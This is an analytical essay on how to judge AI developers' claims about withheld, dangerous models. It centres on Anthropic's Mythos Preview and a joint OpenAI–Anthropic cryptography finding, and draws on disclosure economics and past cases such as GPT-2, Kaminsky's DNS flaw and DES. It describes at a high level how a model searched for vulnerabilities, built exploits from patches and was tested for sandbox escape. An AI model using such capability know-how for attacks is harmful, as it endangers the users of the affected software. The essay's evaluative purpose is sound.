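# Judging announcements of dangerous AI capabilities, and what developers should disclose when they withhold a model

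## What is withheld when a developer announces a dangerous capability?

An AI developer that judges a model, or something a model has found, too dangerous to release may still announce the danger to the public. An *opaque announcement* is a public claim about a capability or finding that omits the details needed to check the claim. Such claims often concern a *withheld model*, which the public cannot use, though selected partners or governments may have access. OpenAI made an early claim of this kind in 2019, when it temporarily withheld its language model GPT-2. Two larger cases followed in 2026.

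On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it had decided not to release publicly, largely because of its skill at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The launch post, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners that would use the model for defence, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but gave details of only a few.

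On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

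### Flaws, attacks and tests

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program or cryptographic scheme that someone could use to defeat its security. An *exploit* is a working method of doing so. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits, because developing an exploit takes skill and time, and modern systems put several barriers in the way. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that when they tested Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, they worried most about its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the parts of an attack and then join those parts together.

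A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so no fix exists. Researchers who find one usually follow *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which they report the flaw privately to the people who can fix it and publish it after a fix or a deadline. The customary deadline is 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. A *false positive* is a reported flaw that turns out not to be one. False positives matter because a tool that finds every real flaw but also raises thousands of false alarms still leaves people the skilled work of telling them apart.

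Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a score. A benchmark *saturates* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles, and the model solved every one on all ten attempts. Developers publish such results in a *system card*, which reports a model's test results and safety findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is 245 pages long.

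Understanding the December case requires the basic idea of *public-key cryptography*, in which each party has two mathematically linked keys, a public key that anyone may hold and a private key that stays secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign a document, and anyone can check the signature. This lets a browser set up a secure connection with a bank it has never contacted before. The security depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In the widely used RSA scheme, for example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from their product is impractical at the sizes in use. People trust such schemes mostly because many have tried to break them and failed.

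If one program implements a cryptographic scheme incorrectly, only that program needs a patch. Mythos Preview found a mistake of this kind in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, that would have let an attacker forge a website's certificate. In December, the two companies reported weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. Such a weakness can affect every program that uses the scheme, and the remedy may be to abandon it. The companies urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, a family of schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The US standards for it rest on different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share the weaknesses.

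### Four things a developer can keep back

A developer can withhold the model, the particular results, the method, or the evidence about reliability. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows that a developer can withhold a model it considers too dangerous to release without staying silent about everything else.

A developer that withholds a model can still publish test results, although outsiders cannot run tests of their own choosing. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, and the company reported failures as well as successes. External testers found that the model could complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code.

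The *results* include findings such as the list of unpatched flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they declined to describe those. They described the search quite fully. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold interesting bugs, and separate copies of the model then worked on separate files. A final copy judged whether each report was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

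A developer can also keep flaws secret without keeping the model that found them secret. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so customers could test its abilities without seeing the list of zero-days.

The *method* may be how the developer built the model or how it used the model to reach a finding. Anthropic withheld part of how it built its model but published the resulting scores. In the system card, it plotted a composite index of benchmark results over time and found that its models' rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. It attributed the rise to advances by its human researchers and ruled out a large speed-up from AI doing the research.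 It conceded that it was "least able to substantiate publicly" this evidence because the details were sensitive, and it gave external reviewers more detail. In December, the two companies withheld how they had used the models, so it is unclear how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did.

*Evidence about reliability* covers failures, false positives, cost and human help. A developer can publish nearly all of it without identifying any specific vulnerability. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. A little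 under a tenth of the checked reports were therefore false positives, and the model had overrated the severity of more than a quarter. Anthropic projected from these rates that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which holds only if the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones.

It is harder to tell how much people helped the model. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it found almost all the vulnerabilities without intervention after the first prompt, but they also described working with it to make some of its browser exploits more severe. Readers of the December statement have less information, because OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the models, results, methods and any evidence about reliability.

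### Four claims in one announcement

The April announcement combined four claims: the capability exists, it exceeds that of earlier models and existing tools, it matters in practice, and withholding the model is the right response. A reader can accept some of these and doubt others.

One good demonstration may be enough to show that a capability *exists*. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and, with no human help after the request, had written an exploit that gave an attacker complete control of the server. The flaw is now public, so specialists can inspect it and confirm that it was real and serious, but they can't confirm from the flaw that a model found it alone.

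The claim that a model *exceeds* its predecessors needs a comparison under equal conditions. Anthropic's most quoted figure compares how often two models could exploit flaws they were given in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. The gap is very large, but these figures count successful attempts, not distinct attacks. When Anthropic turned the exercise into a formal test of 250 trials, almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, and the setup left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences. With those two bugs removed, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

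A comparison with earlier models from the same company also leaves out the other tools defenders already have. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had provided no comparison with existing automated security tools. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, made an informal comparison on daniel.haxx.se (2026). The post said that a Mythos report had described about twenty bugs with barely any false positives, but that earlier AI tools had each led to more fixes. Those tools had searched the code first, when there were presumably more bugs to find, so we can't tell from the number of fixes which tool is better.

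Whether a capability matters in practice depends on the targets that attackers actually face. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a *third-party evaluation* of Mythos Preview, meaning a test by a body other than the developer. The model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, and no model had completed such tasks before April 2025, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. But the simulated networks had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute concluded the model surpassed its predecessors but could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The tests are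 therefore good evidence of progress but much weaker evidence of practical danger.

The claim that *withholding is the right response* depends on forecasts, such as how soon rivals will have the same capability and whether defenders can use the head start, and on a view of who should bear the burden of waiting, so no test score can establish it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that other companies would have comparable models within six to 18 months. A head start helps only if people can patch in the meantime. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them, though the 90-day window was still open. Anthropic also stated that its own safety policy had not required it to withhold the model. In June 2026, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same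 class, citing greater confidence in its safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Proof that would help an attacker

A complete description of an unpatched browser exploit would prove that the exploit exists, but it would also let anyone who read it use the exploit. The risk of harm from true information becoming known is called an *information hazard*. Even announcing a fix carries some of this risk because, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, a patch shows attackers where the bug was. Their model turned published patches for the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, into working exploits, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000.

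The danger from an ordinary software vulnerability shrinks as people install the fix, so a developer can promise to publish the details later. Carlini and colleagues promised details of the vulnerabilities they had mentioned within 135 days of reporting each one. Meanwhile, they published *hash commitments*, short fingerprints of secret documents that let anyone check that the documents have not changed. They acknowledged that a fingerprint doesn't show what a document contains, and that the file could even be empty. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no comparable date in December. A mathematical weakness stays dangerous for as long as people use the affected scheme, and the two companies don't expect to finish moving even their own systems away from it until the first half of 2027.

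The developer that decides what is too dangerous to publish also gains from being believed, because a claim of danger advertises the product's power. Khlaaf argued that withholding Mythos Preview served Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to validate the company's claims. Martin remarked that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from marketing. The friend's view seems too strong as a general rule, because a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and a company that keeps a product off the market gives up sales. But the motive does mean that the company's claim should count for less than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain.

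According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely in December on what to disclose and when, and the National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to suspend their cryptography research.

In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic appeared to be acting responsibly, but objected that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They wanted to know the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, which would help an attacker very little. They asked for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but not for general release of the model.

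## What can an outsider infer from the announcement alone?

A reader who cannot test a withheld model still learns something from its developer's announcement. The amount depends on how likely the developer was to make the same announcement if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a way to calculate this.

### The announcement as evidence

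The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a developer announces that its new model is a dangerous leap beyond existing ones. Before the announcement, a reader puts the probability of such a leap at 0.3 (the *prior*). The reader thinks the developer would announce this with probability 0.9 if the leap is real and 0.4 if it is not, either through honest error or to get attention. Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 involve a real leap, and 270 of those lead to an announcement. The other 700 lead to 280 announcements. The leap is real in 270 of the 550 announcements, so the reader's new probability (the *posterior*) is about 0.49.

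The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. The *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.96, which is again a probability of 0.49. Suppose an outside body then tests the model and gets a positive result that is eight times as likely if the leap is real as if it is not. This multiplies the odds by eight, to 7.7, and raises the probability to about 0.89.

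The factor of eight depends on the test being independent of the developer. If the developer picked the tasks, or could have kept a bad result private, a positive result becomes more likely even if there was no leap, and the factor falls below eight.

A developer with more to gain from exaggeration is more likely to make the announcement without a real leap. The table varies only that probability.

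| Chance of an announcement if there is no leap | Probability of a leap after the announcement | Probability after a positive test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

In the bottom row, the developer would make the announcement just as readily either way, so the reader learns nothing from it and stays at 0.3. The last column varies much less than the middle one, so people who disagree about the developer's motives can still reach similar conclusions about the model if they have a good independent test.

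They may also disagree because they started from different priors. A reader who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.2 after the announcement and 0.67 after the test. Each claim in an announcement also needs its own estimates. A developer can easily check whether one exploit works, so an honest mistake about that is unlikely, but a claim to surpass every existing tool is much easier to get wrong.

### Why silence about the details is hard to read

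A developer also chooses how much proof to include in an announcement, and economists have studied what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) uses the example of someone selling a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to disclose the true number, even when it is low.

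Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He has to, because the buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

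Economists call the process *unravelling*. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose their grades, an employer will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then prefers to disclose, which lowers the employer's expectation for the rest to 2.45, and so on down to the lowest average.

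Applied directly to an opaque announcement, this reasoning implies that a developer that shows no proof has none, because it would have shown any it had. But both results assume that disclosure has no downside for the seller and that buyers can check what the seller discloses. Milgrom also assumes that buyers can tell when the seller is concealing something. An AI developer that openly withholds its evidence meets that last condition but not the first, because disclosing dangerous evidence has serious downsides.

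Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This is close to the "highlight reel" that Schneier and Lie complained about in April. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic described only bugs that already had patches, so it could not choose its examples freely.

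Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. Smith derives the general condition, which a simple case illustrates. Let *x* be the strength of a developer's evidence. Outsiders know only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the developer publishes, outsiders see *x* and credit the developer with *x*, but the disclosure cost *c* reduces its payoff to *x* − *c*. If it stays silent, outsiders credit it with *P*, the average strength among developers that stay silent.

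- The developer publishes when *x* − *c* is at least *P*, so the cut-off is *T* = *P* + *c*.
- Silent developers lie evenly between 0 and *T*, so their average is *P* = *T*/2.
- Putting the second equation into the first gives *T* = *T*/2 + *c*, and therefore *T* = 2*c* and *P* = *c*.

With a cost of 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent, and outsiders should rate a silent developer at 0.1. With a cost of 0.3, everyone below 0.6 stays silent, and the right rating is 0.3. At zero cost, Grossman and Milgrom's full disclosure result returns. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and outsiders learn nothing from silence. The exact cut-off depends on outsiders seeing *x* precisely. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu found in *Disclosure under noisy information processing* that if reports reach investors through imperfect intermediaries such as auditors, a low cost no longer prevents full disclosure,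 and a higher cost produces two possible cut-offs.

In accounting research, *c* often stands for the loss a firm suffers when competitors learn its secrets. Disclosing an information hazard also brings a loss. A developer that publishes an unpatched exploit to prove a claim can expect blame and perhaps lawsuits, and if it cares about the victims, it also counts the harm to them. It weighs these losses against the credit it would gain.

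But Verrecchia's model assumes that outsiders know the size of *c*. When *c* is the danger of publishing a document, outsiders cannot judge it without reading the document. They must rely largely on the developer's own estimate, and the developer has a reason to overstate the danger, because the greater outsiders believe it is, the better they will think of a developer that stays silent.

The hazard also tends to grow with the strength of the finding. Smith notes that critics of the simple model ask why the cost should be the same for every firm, and describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only moderate news because very good news provokes a harmful response from others. Suppose developers can publish evidence up to 0.8 without harm but cannot publish anything stronger. The cut-off, calculated as before, is then about 0.43. Developers below it stay silent because their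 evidence is weak, and those above 0.8 stay silent because theirs is dangerous to publish. Outsiders cannot tell the two groups apart, even though nearly a third of the silent developers have evidence above 0.8.

Outsiders may not know whether the developer has the information. Anthropic may have compared Mythos Preview with existing security tools and disliked the result, or it may never have made the comparison that Khlaaf found missing. A 1985 model by Dye, which Smith also covers, addresses this uncertainty. If disclosure is free but outsiders think there is an even chance that the developer has no figures, a developer that has them will conceal any result below about 0.41 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

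It therefore makes sense to judge a developer's silence item by item. A developer loses almost nothing by publishing evidence about reliability, such as a false-alarm rate. If it plausibly has these figures and leaves them out, readers should count the omission against it. They should infer much less from a missing exploit. The inference also changes with time. Christina Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, notes that the cut-off for disclosure falls as the cost of disclosure falls. Once most users have installed a patch, a developer has a weaker excuse for still refusing to describe the bug.

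### What unverifiable statements can convey

Outsiders cannot verify some statements in these announcements, including those about what a developer believes. In April, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model's capabilities "could reshape cybersecurity". Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that people can send freely but nobody can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and most opaque announcements fall between them.

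Cheap talk can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will, in effect, report only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

Suppose, for example, that a leap is equally likely to be any size between 0 and 1, and that the developer has a bias of *b*, meaning it wants readers to overestimate the leap by that amount. The developer calls leaps below some boundary *a* "modest" and those above it "large". Readers who hear "modest" guess *a*/2, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "large" guess (1 + *a*)/2. A developer whose leap is exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two words, so the belief it prefers, *a* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two guesses. This gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*. With no bias,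 the boundary is at 0.5. With a bias of 0.1, it falls to 0.3, so "large" covers everything from 0.3 to 1 and readers who hear it should guess 0.65. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the words carry no information.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a sender can reveal everything when the receiver wants the same thing, but that when their interests are completely opposed, the receiver can do no better than ignore the message. The interests of AI developers and the public are closer on some subjects than on others. Both want people to install security updates quickly, so a developer's plain warning to do so deserves some weight. Their interests differ much more when the developer describes how far it is ahead of its rivals.

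### Costly signals

Actions can be more convincing than words, but only under a condition that Spence (1973) worked out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, an employer cannot tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. Education does not change what a worker is worth, but reaching level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not reach a level above 1, because it would cost them more than the extra pay, while more productive workers will reach any level below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly.

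The signal separates people who have the quality from people who don't because it is easier for the first group to send. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing. A developer's gesture, however hard it was to make, is therefore informative only if it would have been harder for a developer with nothing to show.

Forgone sales are weak evidence of capability. A company with a mediocre model gives up little by withholding it, so it can send this signal more easily than a company with a remarkable one. Withholding is better evidence that the company believes the model is dangerous, because a company that expects a release to end in disaster loses less by waiting than one that doesn't.

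Anthropic may have given up less than it seemed by withholding Mythos Preview. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), Richard Whaling of the security startup Charlemagne Labs said that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve the model widely. He shared the company's concern about misuse but thought the shortage also contributed to the decision. Anthropic also planned to charge participants in the limited release once their free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (tokens are the pieces of text AI companies bill by).

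The *usage credits* were worth up to $100 million, and Anthropic gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. Nolan reported that the company's revenue was running at $30 billion a year, so the credits came to a little over one day's revenue. They presumably cost Anthropic less than that, because it only had to supply the computing. A company with an ordinary model could afford the same gesture, and might make it to win customers. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the project was both a responsible safety initiative and good for Anthropic's brand.

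The access that came with the credits is a better signal than the money. The partners employ skilled security engineers, who would soon notice if the model found nothing. A developer with a poor model would therefore risk embarrassment in front of some of the largest buyers of AI. An outsider can reasonably infer from the offer of access that Anthropic had a useful model and expected it to perform well. The offer is much weaker evidence that the model was too dangerous to release more widely.

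A company's decision to replace its own cryptography early comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. OpenAI and Anthropic set a 2027 deadline for moving their own systems, replacing a target several years away, and they plan to finish critical systems sooner. A rushed migration is expensive and disruptive, and a company that knows of a real weakness has more reason to undertake one than a company that made the weakness up.

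But both companies were going to migrate anyway, so only the extra expense of hurrying counts as a signal. Companies without findings of their own may hurry too, because governments advise it or because they fear quantum computers. 444.hu's *Az OpenAI és az Anthropic szerint az ő felfedezéseik miatt adott ki* (2026) reports that eight large AI companies signed an open letter urging a move to stronger encryption standards. As of 6 December 2026, the faster migration is still largely a promise. Outsiders will be able to check part of it later, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which cryptographic schemes they offer. If the companies keep to the schedule, that will be good evidence that they believed in the weaknesses, but it will not show how large a part AI played in finding them.

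### The argument from commercial motive

Other critics besides Khlaaf and Martin also discount such warnings because of the companies' commercial interest. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, endorsed the argument of Brian Phillips of the Ringer that wildly overwrought claims have driven the AI industry from the start, and that many of them are about the destructive potential of its products. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that many of the industry's most vocal critics see such warnings as self-serving because they make the companies look more valuable. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called the pattern "scare, hype, release", noting that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the April announcement and that the company released a version with guardrails two months later.

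Anthropic had money at stake. In April investors valued it at about $380 billion, and it was reportedly preparing to go public. But the rise in its valuation is weak evidence of hype, since investors would also pay more for a company with a real breakthrough. They had other reasons to pay more, such as revenue figures that, according to Nolan, implied a 58% jump in March, before the announcement.

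A company planning a share offering may try to please investors by stressing danger or by playing it down. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes how the two companies took opposite approaches in September, when both were hoping for record offerings. OpenAI warned that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and limited the most powerful functions to trusted testers. Anthropic loosened its safeguards, so some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions on cybersecurity work. A reader therefore cannot tell from the motive alone which way a particular statement is likely to be wrong.

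The worked example also shows why a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. The motive raises only the chance that a developer without a leap will announce one. If that chance rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the reader's estimate returns to the prior of 0.3 but falls no lower. The announcement would count against the claim only if developers without a leap were more likely to make such announcements than developers with one. That could happen if companies with real breakthroughs tended to keep quiet about them, but the critics would need to argue for it separately.

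Defenders of the companies can also reply that false alarms damage a company's reputation. Spence's model deals with job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. AI developers announce new models several times a year, so like other repeat sellers, they have a reason to be accurate now so that buyers will believe them later. A company about to sell shares also risks legal liability if it misleads investors.

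However, there may be little trust left to protect. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that warnings about AI were the main cause of the public's negative view of it. He blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. If he is right, many readers already assume a value closer to 0.9 than to 0.4, and another warning will hardly change their estimate.

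Concern for its reputation also deters a company from making false claims only if people eventually find out that they were false, which is hard when the claims are opaque. Anthropic restricted Mythos during the two months after announcing it, so one would expect no disaster in that time whether the warning was sound or exaggerated. Marcus's observation that the world had not ended by then therefore doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated. The June release is ambiguous in the same way, because Anthropic could credit its new safeguards and outsiders could not test how dangerous the model was without them.

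## How did earlier claims with withheld evidence turn out?

Outsiders have had time to check some older claims whose evidence was withheld. The best-known ones concern a language model, a flaw in the internet's address system, two US cryptographic standards and a spying campaign.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt into a page or more of plausible text. It had 1.5 billion *parameters* (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), over ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei, warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but released a technical paper and a model less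 than a tenth of the size.

OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to give the field time to discuss the problem before many did so. It then released larger versions, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could use each version, how soon others would replicate it and whether there were signs of misuse.

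At first, few outsiders could check the claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and that it had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and Nvidia said the risks were still very far away. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the move would slow research without really improving safety in the long term. Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University called it "amazingly responsible".

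Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that copying the model would mean renting 80 graphics processors for a month at a cost of about $50,000, and that trial and error might double that. Howard expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not.

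The estimate held up well. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-sized copy. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling soon published one. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues), put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported that the model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most test sets. They released the model partly because they thought such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They also rebuilt the dataset that OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the rebuilt version nearly 500,000 times a month.

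When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of them doing so, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its research partners had shown that misuse was possible. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version.

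The small difference between those scores makes the lack of misuse more informative. Hardly anyone had the full model, but an almost equally convincing version had been public since August, so limited access is a weak explanation for the lack of misuse. Three months is still a short time to look for harm.

Jack Clark, another author of the announcement and later a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed it in *Import AI* in 2024. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been smaller than OpenAI expected. He explained that OpenAI had imagined what an equally skilled organisation with bad intentions would do, but few such organisations exist, and misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Clark also thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments to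 support its list, and that withholding the model had provoked people into copying it.

OpenAI was right that GPT-2 was a real advance, and it correctly predicted the kinds of misuse but expected them too soon. It is still debatable whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. The decision delayed a public full-sized copy by about six months, and nobody can say how much harm, if any, that prevented.

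### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Dan Kaminsky's 2008 announcement had included a patch and a date for full disclosure, but no software patch could stop people from believing false news, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

Kaminsky, a security researcher, had found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study of the affair, dates the first private notifications to 19 March and a detailed briefing at a meeting of DNS specialists to 31 March. Kaminsky announced the flaw publicly on 8 July, the same day that several large software makers released patches. He urged everyone to install them, promised the details in 30 days, and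 asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime. CircleID reported that the aim was to press companies and internet providers to update while attackers still lacked the details.

Many experts didn't believe Kaminsky's claim. Some called him a glory hound who was rehashing an old flaw, according to Linux Journal's *Details of DNS Glitch Slip into the Wild*. Kaminsky privately gave some of the doubters details, and one of them, Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, then said publicly that Kaminsky had been right.

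Ptacek's endorsement was persuasive because he had the skill to judge the flaw, had heard the details, and could endorse the claim only by admitting a public mistake. A critic in that position is much less likely than a friend or business partner to endorse a false claim. The patches were also evidence, since competing companies would have been very unlikely to coordinate a release without a real flaw to fix.

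The secret lasted 13 days, until Halvar Flake, a specialist in taking software apart, posted a guess about the flaw on 21 July. Flake knew little about DNS and had been reading a beginner's text on it. techpartner.news quotes Flake as having "little hope for having gotten close to the truth", but the guess was right, and Matasano published a post confirming it. The firm soon removed the post and apologised, but eWeek noted that people could still find it through Google. CircleID's *Day 30* describes the full talk, which Kaminsky gave on 6 August as planned. By then, specialists could see for themselves that the flaw was real and serious.

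Kaminsky's announcement contained no technical details, yet it helped others find the flaw. Experts now knew that DNS contained something worth looking for, and because products from many companies needed a patch at once, the flaw was probably in the design they shared. Howard similarly argued about GPT-2 that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. According to a report reproduced by CGISecurity (2008), if Flake could work out an attack within a few weeks, plenty of less scrupulous people could too.

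The private briefings also created a risk, because any expert who learns enough to vouch for a secret can also leak it, even by accident. Flake guessed the flaw without inside help, but Matasano could confirm the guess only because Kaminsky had told Ptacek. According to Linux Journal, Ptacek said the firm had written its post in advance, for use once the details were public, and published it by mistake.

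### Two standards backed by the National Security Agency

Outsiders settled most of the questions about GPT-2 and the DNS flaw within months, but took years to do the same for two cryptographic standards that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped to shape.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, wrote that the NSA had given IBM technical advice, and that the government had published the entire algorithm but not the reasons behind its design. Outsiders could therefore test the cipher but had to take those reasons on trust. The strangest parts were the *S-boxes*, fixed tables that replace one short string of bits with another. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* recounts that IBM claimed 17 person-years of analysis had gone into the cipher's inner workings, while some people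 feared that the NSA had planted a trapdoor that would let it read messages. A Senate committee with full security clearance investigated in 1978. It kept its findings classified but published a summary that cleared the NSA of improper involvement.

Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called *differential cryptanalysis*. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher's rounds of scrambling. DES has 16 rounds. *Applied Cryptography* notes that with any fewer, the technique would have broken DES faster than trying every key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports Coppersmith's explanation that IBM's team had known about the technique in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. The team had kept this secret for 18 years for national security reasons, he said,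 because the technique was so powerful.

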